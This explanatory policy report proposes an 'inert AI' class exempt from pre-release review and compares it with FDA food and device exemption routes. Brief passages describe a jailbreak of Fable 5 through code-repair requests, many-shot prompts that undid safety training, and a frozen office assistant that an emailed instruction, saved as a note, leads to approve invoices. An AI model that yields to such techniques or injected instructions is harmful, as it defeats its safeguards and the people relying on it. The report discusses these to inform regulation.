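# Pre-approved release of inert AI: frozen models, tamper-resistant hardware and advanced materials

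## What inert AI means and why a release review might exempt it

An inert AI system is one that cannot learn or act by itself once it leaves its maker. Its internal parameters are fixed, it keeps no memory between uses, its outputs stay within a bounded range, and it is protected against alteration. A camera with sealed software that sorts good bolts from bad ones comes close to this definition, but a chatbot that remembers its users and can spend their money does not. An authority that reviews AI systems before release might exempt inert systems as a class, without examining each one.

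No existing legal class is called "inert AI", and no standard proposal uses the term. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk, which is a different distinction. The account below builds the class from AI law, from the regulation of food, medical devices and chemicals, from hardware security, and from proposals for AI that works as a tool.

### Weights, training and agents

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that use long chains of arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or a paragraph. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, typically has billions of them. Training sets their values. The developer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts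 the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Engineers use the word "inference" for running a trained network on new inputs to compute outputs. Inference ordinarily reads the network's weights without changing them, so a chatbot does not automatically learn from the people who talk to it. It learns from them only if somebody builds a further step that feeds their conversations back into training.

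A trained model computes an output and stops. Ordinary software around it, called a scaffold, can feed outputs back in as new inputs and connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a robot arm. Together, the model and scaffold can work as an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal. The same weights may answer single questions in one product and run unattended for hours in another. This is a problem for any rule that classifies models alone, because the two products may differ only in the scaffold.

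### Review before release, and exemptions from it

Premarket review means that an authority examines a product before anyone may sell or release it. In the United States, for example, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. Reviews take time and money for both regulators and companies. Regulators therefore often pair them with class exemptions, which let every product that meets stated criteria skip individual review. American food law, for instance, exempts substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

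Nobody reviews an exempt item individually before release, so the exemption criteria must be clear enough that both the maker and any later inspector can tell whether the item meets them. The criteria must also be strict enough that an item meeting them is unlikely to cause serious harm.

An exemption matters when the law holds back every product until an authority clears it, because it can let a harmless device reach the market months sooner. Makers of harmless devices don't need one if the law reviews only a few designated products. American AI policy in 2026 has moved between these two approaches.

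### American practice in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order on such models. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) quoted him as saying they would reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, that would bar the release of such a model until its developer proved it safe. Five days later Hassett drew back, telling CNBC that nobody at the White House had in mind "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026).

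The order that President Trump signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much narrower than drug approval. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, determines the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security pointed out that a compulsory scheme would need a statute behind it, and that the order invokes none.

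Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which restrict the goods and technology that may go to foreigners. It suspended access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for all customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export control authorities of this kind. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that the legal fit was strained. The export list has no category for model weights because in May 2025 the same administration rescinded the rule that would have created one.

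Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. By its account, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. It also conceded that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

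Meanwhile, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. A broad launch followed after the administration gave what Axios, a news site, called the green light on July 8. Adam Conner describes these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. The Center is a progressive think tank critical of this administration, but the inference looks reasonable, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight has strong reason to wait for permission.

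It is doubtful whether this amounts to a safety review. Before the order, Tech Policy Press argued that a model that goes to the NSA for classified evaluation and then on sale has not passed a safety review, but has only entered one country's intelligence apparatus early. The distinction matters for any exemption because an authority that excuses a class of products from a safety review needs some idea of what the review would have tested and what counts as passing.

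The administration finished its framework for release reviews in August but did not publish it, and almost nothing about it is on the public record. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House, reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. During a review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the unknowns. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the White House declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite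 an agreement in September.

Even so, the leaks show that the framework already exempts some classes in practice. Axios' sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, which would include practically every maker of factory cameras. It also leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed this with three people familiar with the policy and noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. This exemption may change, since officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

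The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles, so treating them alike would add paperwork without equal protection. This argument is persuasive for models already in circulation, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, but much less so for the weeks before release, when the developer still controls the weights and a review could change something. It also gives no reason to think open models are harmless. Their lag in capability is a better reason, but only while that lag lasts.

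An open-weight model is close to the opposite of an inert one as defined at the start, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it, give it a memory and connect it to tools. American practice thus distinguishes between systems by capability and business model, apparently without considering how they work after release.

Calls for a fuller scheme continue. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish AI hazard levels, each with required safeguards, modeled on nuclear hazard categories and the laboratory biosafety levels for microbes. The proposal focuses on the dangerous end of the scale, but the scale would also need criteria for its lowest level.

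### The five properties

One way to define that bottom step is to ask what makes a test before release a good guide to behaviour afterwards. Each use of the system computes an output *y* = *f*(*w*, *s*, *x*), where *w* is the weights, *s* is whatever the system has kept from earlier uses, *x* is the current input, and *f* is the program that does the arithmetic. Each of the five properties restricts a different part of this computation.

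A model has fixed weights if *w* stays the same after release, so the model in use next year is the one the reviewer tested. Engineers call such a model frozen, and medical regulators call it locked.

No retained state means that *s* returns to the same starting value before every use. Much of an AI system's memory sits outside the weights, in notes, files or a database that the model reads later, and freezing the weights does not stop that memory from growing. The definition also needs to state how long one "use" can last, because wiping the memory between conversations achieves little if a single conversation can run for a month.

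With both of these in place, *y* depends only on the current input and any randomness the maker has built in, so earlier uses do not affect later ones. The input can still change the output a great deal. A language model, for example, behaves differently when its prompt contains new instructions or worked examples. This effect, called in-context learning, does not change the weights.

"No action channel" means that the output *y* may reach a person or a display, but goes on to a machine, an account or a network only if a person decides to send it. The output can then cause harm only through somebody's choice, which gives some protection, though it is weak if that person approves everything.

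An AI has bounded outputs if *y* always falls within a set that its maker can describe in advance, such as two labels or a temperature between 0 and 100 degrees. The Fable 5 dispute shows why the source of the bound matters. Anthropic's safeguards made dangerous outputs hard to obtain, but the company expected that someone would eventually find a general way around them. A classifier with two possible labels, however, cannot print attack code whatever its user types, because it can only return one of those labels.

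Physical integrity means that changing *w*, *f* or the parts that enforce the other limits requires defeating strong protection and preferably leaves traces. This helps ensure that the device in the field matches the one the reviewer examined.

The properties are logically separate. Each system in the table below has one of them and lacks the other four.

| Property | A system with this property alone |
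|---|---|
| Fixed weights | A coding assistant that its maker never retrains, but that keeps project notes, runs commands by itself, writes any text and sits on a server where staff can swap the model file |
| No retained state | A customer-service agent that starts every case blank, though its owner retrains it weekly, lets it issue refunds and write freely, and runs it on an ordinary server |
| No action channel | A chatbot that only shows text on a screen, yet remembers its users, learns from them every night, writes on any subject and runs from an editable file |
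| Bounded outputs | A spam filter that answers only "spam" or "not spam", while it learns from every click, stores sender histories, deletes mail by itself and runs as ordinary software |
| Physical integrity | A household robot whose sealed processor erases itself if anyone opens it, and which goes on learning, remembering, moving and talking |

The label "frozen" or "tamper-proof" on an AI product therefore covers only one of the five properties. A system can have all five and still be wrong every time, or dangerous to rely on. The term "inert" comes from chemistry, where it doesn't guarantee safety either. Asbestos is chemically very stable, but breathing its fibres causes cancer.

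### Four test cases

Definitions of this sort tend to look tidy until someone applies them, so four cases will recur.

- A factory camera hangs over a conveyor belt and photographs each part. A small network, which the supplier trained once, labels the part "pass" or "reject". In some plants a worker removes the rejects; in others the signal drives a gate.
- A manufacturer builds a language model into a chip, with the weights laid down in the circuitry, so that a different model needs a different chip. The user enters text on any subject and gets text back.
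- A frozen generator of molecules, trained on known compounds, proposes new ones with properties that the user requests. Its output is a chemical structure written as a string of characters. What happens to that structure is up to the user.
- A company sells a polymer designed with AI. A model suggested the recipe, chemists made and tested the material, and the finished plastic contains no software.

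The polymer is on the list because "advanced materials" can mean two things. It can mean materials that were designed with AI but contain none. It can also mean materials that themselves compute a fixed function. For example, patterned layers of plastic can steer incoming light onto one detector for one shape and onto another detector for a different shape, so the structure of the material plays the role that weights play in a program. It is unclear whether a review of AI systems should cover the polymer at all, since chemicals regulators already do. The patterned layers perform the computation themselves, so a reviewer would want to know what it takes to change them.

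## How regulators approve whole classes of products in advance

Food and medical device regulators have let products skip individual review for decades, and their records give some idea of how an exemption for inert AI might turn out. The examples below are American because the FDA runs several exemption routes and has been fairly open in publishing figures on one of them. The routes differ mainly in who decides whether a product qualifies and whether the FDA ever learns the product exists.

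### Food ingredients that experts recognize as safe

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 requires a company to obtain FDA approval before it adds a new substance to food. Without an exception, even salt and vinegar would have needed formal review. Congress therefore excluded from the definition of "food additive" any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) under the conditions of its intended use. Companies don't need FDA approval to use a GRAS substance in this way.

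A GRAS ingredient must meet the same safety standard as an approved additive, a reasonable certainty of no harm. According to the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis behind a reform the agency proposed in 2026, a GRAS claim needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as an additive. The data that establish safety must also be public, and qualified experts must generally accept the conclusion. For ingredients in use before 1958, long experience of eating them can replace laboratory studies.

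The words "conditions of its intended use" limit GRAS status to particular foods and amounts. For example, FDA regulations list caffeine as GRAS in cola-type drinks at up to 0.02%. That listing did not cover the caffeinated alcoholic drinks that became popular in the late 2000s, and in 2010 the FDA warned four manufacturers that the caffeine in their drinks was an unapproved additive.

The exemption for substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) has stricter formal requirements than the approval it replaces, since it takes the same evidence plus publication and expert agreement. But it is much easier to get in practice, because the company applies the test itself. The company may conclude that its own substance is GRAS, often after consulting experts it has hired, and start selling it without telling the FDA.

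A company that wants some reassurance can send the FDA a notice. The best outcome is a "no questions" letter, which means the agency has no questions at that time about the company's conclusion. It is not an approval. The agency may instead reply that the notice does not sufficiently support the conclusion, or the company may ask the agency to stop evaluating the notice.

The FDA accepted its first notice in 1998 and had filed 1,309 by March 2025, of which 1,234 concerned human food. It had finished reviewing 1,215 of those. It issued "no questions" letters for 961 (79%), found an insufficient basis in 23, and stopped reviewing the other 231 at the company's request.

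Those 231 withdrawals are more troubling than the 23 refusals, because a company that expects a bad answer can withdraw its notice and sell the substance anyway. *A Regulatory Mirage* (Ronholm and Hansen, 2026), an analysis for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, points out that the FDA's own account of the system describes substances reaching the market after such withdrawals. Companies also withdraw notices for routine reasons, such as gaps in the paperwork, and some file again later, so the number of unsafe substances among the 231 is unknown.

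Nobody knows how many substances companies have declared GRAS without notifying the FDA. The commonly cited figure of 1,000 comes from a 2011 study based on interviews with people in the food industry and on public notices and reports. The FDA treats it as the minimum in a range of 1,000 to 3,000 and uses the midpoint, 2,000, as its main estimate. If that is right, the agency has received notices for only about 40% of the substances that companies have marketed as GRAS.

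These figures leave out most flavourings, which have their own system. A panel convened by the flavour industry's trade association has evaluated 3,016 substances. FDA regulations authorize 1,256 of them as flavours and prohibit 20. The other 1,740 rest on the panel's judgement.

About one in five notices no longer pending at the FDA ended without a "no questions" letter, even though the companies had been confident enough to submit them voluntarily. If the same rate applied to 2,000 unnotified substances, the makers of roughly 400 could not have obtained a letter at the first attempt. This is only a rough illustration, since the rate for unnotified substances could be higher or lower, but it suggests how much an authority can miss when the maker alone decides whether a product qualifies.

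### The proposal to make notices compulsory

On August 11, 2026 the FDA proposed to end the voluntary system for notifying it that a substance is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). A company that concludes that a new use of a substance is GRAS would have to send a full notice covering the substance's identity, manufacture, the amount people would eat and the evidence for its safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026). The FDA would have up to 45 days to decide whether the notice is complete enough to file, then 180 days to evaluate the substance, with two possible extensions of 90 days each.

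That adds up to 405 days, but according to a law firm's summary of the proposal (Covington, 2026), a company could sell the substance before it sends the notice and throughout the evaluation. The FDA acknowledges that it has no authority to require advance approval of GRAS substances. The agency would consider the duty to notify fulfilled once it files the notice, whatever it later concludes about safety, though a company that withdrew its notice would no longer be in compliance.

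Substances already on sale would get easier terms. For one year after the rule takes effect, their makers could send a short submission with the substance's name, its uses and amounts, and proof of earlier sale, but would not need to include safety evidence. The FDA would put these substances on a public list without necessarily having reviewed them.

A substance would need no new notice if, for example, the FDA had already issued a "no questions" letter for the same use, or an FDA regulation already listed the substance as generally recognized as safe (GRAS). Approval by the flavour industry's panel alone would not exempt a substance.

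A company that failed to file a notice would face no new penalty. According to Covington, the FDA says it plans to treat a missing notice as one factor in deciding which substances to examine after they reach the market.

Consumer Reports considers the proposal far too weak. Ronholm and Hansen object that people could still eat a new ingredient before any official had looked at it, and that the short submissions would give the names of hidden substances but not the reasons for thinking them safe. The FDA would then have to prove harm before it could act. They compare this to the 1906 American food law, which a 1938 statute replaced to make companies show safety first.

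They also expect companies to rush new ingredients into shops to qualify for the short form. Companies would have that incentive, but less time to act on it than this account suggests. A substance would qualify only if its maker had sold it before the rule took effect, 60 days after publication of the final rule, and the extra year is for paperwork. Companies could still use the months before the final rule appears, since the proposal has already given them notice.

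Another objection is that the proposal would let companies keep some safety data from disclosure under freedom of information law. In principle this should affect only supplementary data, since the GRAS test requires the essential evidence to be public. But outside scientists would find it hard to check that a company had withheld only supplementary data.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest, another consumer group, was more welcoming. CSPI (2026) called the proposal an important step but said it leaves a major gap for chemicals already in food. It also urged New York's governor to sign a state bill requiring disclosure of the safety evidence, but the governor vetoed the bill.

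The industry's response was mostly polite. The Meat Institute, which represents meat companies, called the proposal a good first step. It asked regulators to leave alone ingredients with an established safety record and to give companies enough time to comply (Ohlemeier, 2026, *Meat Institute*). FMI, an association of food retailers and producers, wants Congress to set a single national standard so that its members do not face different rules in each state. It also said that the proposal shows the limits of what the FDA can do under existing law (Ohlemeier, 2026, *FMI Statement on FDA's Proposed Rule on GRAS Food Safety Process*).

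Harrison and Smith (2026), two lawyers who advise food companies, argue in *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule* that if there is no real penalty for failing to submit a compulsory notice, companies with good evidence and a reputation to lose will file while those with poor evidence keep quiet. The FDA then cannot prioritize the unreported substances until it discovers them some other way.

Requiring companies to report when they conclude that an ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS) does not address companies that never reach that conclusion. One of the FDA's own examples is tara flour, which is ground from the seeds of a South American tree. The flour was associated with about 400 reports of illness before the manufacturer recalled the product containing it, and the FDA found no sign that the firm had ever concluded that the flour was GRAS.

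The same lawyers doubt that the FDA has enough staff to read the submissions it would receive. The agency expects 2,418 short ones for human food alone. Makers of dietary supplements must already notify the FDA of certain health claims, and the lawyers say those notices now mostly sit unread in a database. They suggest a simple public register instead, with legal protection for companies that volunteer a full notice. Harrison and Smith represent the businesses that would bear the costs, but Consumer Reports also cites warnings from FDA staff about capacity. According to *RFK Jr’s food policy priorities need more resources to implement* (Zimmerman, 2026), Heidi Overton, the nominee to lead the FDA, said in September that the agency needs more support to make notices compulsory.

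The proposal may also fail in court. In 2016 the FDA conceded that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require GRAS notices, but left open whether it had implied authority. A federal court upheld the voluntary system in 2021, according to JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?* Since then the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies. But Consumer Reports cites a legal analysis according to which the FDA has the authority to require even review before sale.

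Comments on the proposal were due on December 9, 2026. Beach (2026) reported that day, in *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule*, that the FDA had extended the deadline because food manufacturers asked for more time. Until the agency issues a final rule, companies can keep declaring substances GRAS without telling the FDA.

### A numerical threshold

The FDA also exempts some substances that people eat in tiny amounts. This "threshold of regulation" exemption has so far covered substances that move into food from packaging or equipment, as Steptoe's *US Food and Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule* notes. A substance can qualify if it makes up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's whole diet, or half a microgram per kilogram of food and drink.

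Suppose a chemical in a plastic tray reaches 10 parts per billion in the food on the tray, and food from such trays makes up 5% of what people eat. The concentration in the diet is then 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 parts per billion, which just passes. The result depends on how widely people use the trays as well as on the chemical, so the same plastic could fail if the trays became twice as popular.

The FDA chose the figure in 1995 after studying how potent known carcinogens are. It reasoned that even if an untested substance turned out to cause cancer, the added lifetime risk at this level would probably stay below one in a million. Known carcinogens don't qualify. The maker must request the exemption and supply the chemical composition and the exposure estimate, but it doesn't have to run new toxicity studies. The FDA decides whether to grant the exemption, publishes a list of exempted uses, and can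 revoke an exemption if new information casts doubt on it.

The 2026 proposal would extend this route to substances that companies add to food deliberately. It would also replace the old limit with a daily intake of 0.025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The new figure looks very different, but the FDA conventionally assumes that an adult consumes 3 kilograms of food and drink a day, so for a 60-kilogram adult the two agree:

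0.5 µg/kg of diet × 3 kg of diet ÷ 60 kg of body weight = 0.025 µg per kg of body weight.

The new limit is stricter for children. They eat more for their size, so the same concentration in food gives them a larger dose per kilogram of body weight.

Ronholm and Hansen argue that the FDA's current threshold of 0.5 parts per billion is unsafe for very potent substances such as PFOA and PFOS, two long-lived industrial chemicals that cause harm at much lower levels. The FDA wants to replace that threshold, but their argument applies equally to the proposed one because the two are equivalent for adults. European food safety authorities advise that people take in no more than 4.4 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a week of PFOA, PFOS and two related chemicals combined. That is about 0.6 nanograms per kilogram a day, a fortieth of what the proposed threshold would allow for a single substance.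 The FDA could refuse an exemption to a chemical it already knew was dangerous, but it would be harder to identify an equally potent chemical that no one had studied.

Their other objection is that exposures add up. Twenty substances that affect the same organ could each be present at 0.5 parts per billion, for a total of 10 parts per billion that no single application would show. Applicants must currently identify each substance, contrary to Consumer Reports' claim that the exemption works without identifying the ingredient, but the exemption does not require them to add up the substances' effects.

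A numerical test for AI would have the same two weaknesses. A limit on a model's size, for instance, could admit a small model specialized in something dangerous. It could also admit a thousand small models, each harmless alone, that someone has connected into a larger system.

The advantage of a numerical criterion over a judgement such as "generally recognized" is that the maker and an inspector can both calculate the number and should get the same answer.

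### Medical devices

US law sorts medical devices by risk before exempting any of them. Since 1976 the FDA has assigned each generic type of device to one of three classes. Class I contains low-risk products, such as tongue depressors. Class II contains products that need particular safeguards, such as powered wheelchairs. Makers of class III products, such as replacement heart valves, must usually prove in a full application that the products are safe and effective.

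Most class I types and some class II types need no premarket submission. The statute exempts a class I type unless it is substantially important in preventing impairment of health or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The FDA decides which class II types to exempt and publishes its decisions. A maker then judges whether its product fits the published description, registers with the agency and lists the product. It must still follow labelling rules and, in most cases, report serious injuries.

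This exemption has a limit that would be useful for AI. A device is not exempt if its maker intends it for a different use from other devices of its type, or if it works by a different fundamental technology. An example in FDA regulations is a surgical instrument that cuts tissue with a laser instead of a metal blade. Under a similar rule for AI, a factory camera would lose its exemption if the supplier replaced its pass-or-reject network with a general language model, even if the camera looked the same and did the same job.

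An authority can get such a list wrong. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to exempt 83 types of class II device from premarket notification, including several kinds of software that analyse medical images. It chose them largely because it had found few injury reports for each type. The department and the FDA withdrew the proposal in April and called its basis flawed. Few reports can mean that a product is safe or that nobody traced the harm back to it. This is a particular risk with software that misses a tumour, because the patient may never learn that the tumour was there.

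Class II devices without an exemption usually reach the market through a 510(k) notification. The maker compares its product with a "predicate", a device already legally on the market, and the FDA clears the new device if it is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the maker must also show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Many makers do this with laboratory tests and no clinical trial.

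A new kind of device has no predicate (an existing device it can be compared with), so it is placed in class III by default, however harmless it is. Its maker can request De Novo classification by submitting evidence about its risks and benefits. The FDA can then place the device in class I or II if it finds that general rules, or special conditions written for that type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. This creates a new device type with published conditions, and later makers can use the device as a predicate.

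The FDA used the De Novo route in 2018 for IDx-DR, a program with a locked algorithm that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. A competitor, EyeArt, reached the market two years later by showing that it was equivalent to IDx-DR. De Novo may be the best model for an inert AI class, because the authority examines one product in depth and then writes down what later products must match.

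The weakness appears when later products themselves become predicates. If each device may differ from its predicate by a small amount *ε*, a device *n* steps down the chain can differ from the original by as much as *nε*. The last device may therefore have little in common with the first, even if every comparison along the way was reasonable.

The best-known case is DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant that the FDA cleared without a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its ancestry in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013 and found 95 earlier devices spread over more than five decades. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

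A product can also keep its clearance after the earlier product it was judged equivalent to is recalled. In 1998 the FDA cleared a surgical sling made by Johnson & Johnson as equivalent to Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen the next year because of complications, but the newer sling's clearance stood. That is defensible if the later product avoids the fault, but the process did not guarantee that anyone would check.

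Medical AI shows the same drift. In a 2023 article in The Lancet Digital Health, Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger mapped the predicates of AI-based devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k). More than a third of these devices had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next along the chain.

Most cleared devices may still be safe. The law professor Ralph Hall found that fewer than one in a hundred devices cleared from 2005 to 2009 had a recall of the most serious kind, though recalls count only the failures that somebody notices. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded in 2011 that comparing a device with earlier ones cannot establish that it is safe and effective, particularly because nobody had systematically assessed many of the original devices. Rules for a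 class of inert AI could limit this problem by requiring developers to compare each new product with the one the authority first examined, instead of with the latest addition to the class.

### Listing, notice and self-declaration

The table sets the routes side by side.

| Route | Who decides that a product qualifies | What the maker files | How the status ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAS today | The company | Nothing, or a voluntary notice | Experts stop agreeing that the use is safe, or the FDA finds that it does not qualify |
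| GRAS under the 2026 proposal | The company | A full notice for new uses, a short one for existing uses | As today |
| Threshold of regulation | The FDA, on request | Composition and expected exposure | The FDA revokes it after new information |
| Exempt device type | The FDA describes the type, and the maker judges the fit | Registration and a product listing | The use or technology changes, or the FDA ends the exemption |
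| De Novo | The FDA | Evidence on risks and benefits | The FDA changes the classification |
| 510(k) | The FDA, by comparison | A comparison with a predicate | The FDA rescinds the clearance, which a predicate's recall does not do automatically |

Self-declaration takes the least work but gives the authority the least information. The exemption for certain polymers in American chemicals law also works this way. With a notice requirement, the authority learns what is on the market, provided that the penalty for not filing is large enough to make careless companies file. The GRAS proposal does not meet this condition. Listing takes the authority more work at the start, but it produces a definite description that makers have to meet and inspectors can check against. Exempt device types combine listing and self-declaration fairly well, because the FDA writes the description and the maker declares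 that its product fits.

Nearly all of these routes treat a product as safe for a particular use. Caffeine is GRAS in cola, and the exemption for tongue depressors covers their intended use. Exempting inert AI on the basis of the five properties alone would require the larger claim that such a system is safe in any use. The camera that labels bolts "pass" or "reject" could have all five properties, and so could a camera that applies the same labels to people at a border. Food and device law would treat the two cameras as different products even if their hardware were identical.

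Ending an exemption tends to take longer than granting one. Companies used partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats, for most of the twentieth century. Strong evidence that trans fats cause heart disease had accumulated by the 1990s, but the FDA did not determine until 2015 that the oils were no longer generally recognized as safe (GRAS). It then gave most manufacturers three more years to remove them.

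Inert AI could be even harder to withdraw. A supplier can fix an ordinary program over the internet, but the protection that keeps strangers from altering a sealed device may also keep its maker from repairing it. Revoking the exemption would stop new sales, but devices already in use would keep running until somebody found and removed them. The authority would therefore need a record of where they went.

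## Models that no longer learn

A tongue depressor made next year will be the same kind of object the FDA exempted, but software that keeps learning from its users may in a year behave unlike anything the regulator tested. Fixing the weights deals with this problem. Regulators have more experience with fixed weights than with the other four properties, and most of that experience comes from medicine.

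### Frozen, deterministic, stateless and unadaptable

A model is frozen if every number set by training keeps its value after release, in every copy and for as long as anyone uses the product. These include numbers that engineers don't usually call weights, such as the stored averages that many image networks use to rescale incoming pictures. Some software recalculates those averages from the pictures it receives in use, so the output can shift even though nobody has retrained the model. Similarly, if a camera rejects parts with a defect score above 0.5 and an operator raises that threshold to 0.9, more bad parts get through even though the network is the same. A rule for frozen models would have to cover the stored averages, the thresholds and the program around the network as well as the weights.

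A frozen model can still give different answers to the same question, so it need not be deterministic. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. For each candidate *i* it computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

It then draws the next word at random with those probabilities. *T* is a setting called the temperature. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches zero, it always picks the higher-scoring word, which ought to make the model deterministic.

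A frozen model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a frozen language model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. Here, the order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

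A frozen system can still carry information from one task to the next by keeping notes. Suppose a frozen office assistant reads an email on Monday that tells it to treat a certain supplier's invoices as pre-approved, and it saves this as a note. On Friday it reads the note and approves an invoice that it would have questioned the week before. The weights are the same on both days, so comparing them would not reveal the change in behavior.

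Even a frozen, deterministic model that keeps nothing between uses can adapt within a single use, through in-context learning. If a prompt contains twenty sentences in an invented code with their translations, a good language model will usually translate the twenty-first. The same mechanism can undo safety training. In 2024 Anthropic researchers filled long prompts with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, and models from several companies then answered such questions too. The effect doesn't carry over to later prompts, but some models now accept prompts as long as several novels. A small network that receives one photograph at a time can adapt far less in this way.

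The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. This is stricter than "frozen", though people often use the two words as synonyms. A frozen chatbot that draws its words at random fails the first condition, and so does the office assistant, because the same invoice gets a different answer after the note. In-context learning passes because the examples are part of the input. The definition worked well for the software of 2019, which mostly took in an image or a few measurements and returned a score.

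### How regulators treat change after approval

The FDA contrasted locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process after release. The AI-based devices it had authorized by 2019 were typically locked. Retraining one would probably have required a new review, and nobody can review an adaptive algorithm every time it learns something. The agency therefore suggested that makers describe future changes and have them reviewed along with the device.

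That was only a proposal, and the paper said it might need new legal authority. Congress provided some in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main food and drug statute. Under that section, a manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorized. The agency issued final guidance on these predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024. In August 2025 it replaced that guidance with the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

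In a plan, the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop and test them and what results they must reach, and assesses their benefits and risks. For instance, the maker of software that finds nodules in lung scans might plan to retrain it on images from another brand of scanner, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 92% of the nodules in a fixed set of test scans. According to the guidance's 2024 edition, plans can cover both updates that engineers install by hand and "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically. StarFish Medical, a device design company, reports that the 2025 edition kept this scope. American device policy thus now allows learning after release if the maker has set the limits beforehand.

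Section 515C also guards against gradual drift when devices are authorized in a chain, each by comparison with an earlier one (its predicate). A maker that claims a new device is equivalent to one with a change plan must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorized, before any changes under the plan.

Only 15 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorized by the end of 2024 had a change plan, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025). Updates of any kind also seem rare. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that 2% of FDA-authorized AI devices reported retraining with new data. Makers may have left some updates out of their public documents, but the typical medical AI product still looks close to frozen, more because of cost and habit than legal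 requirements.

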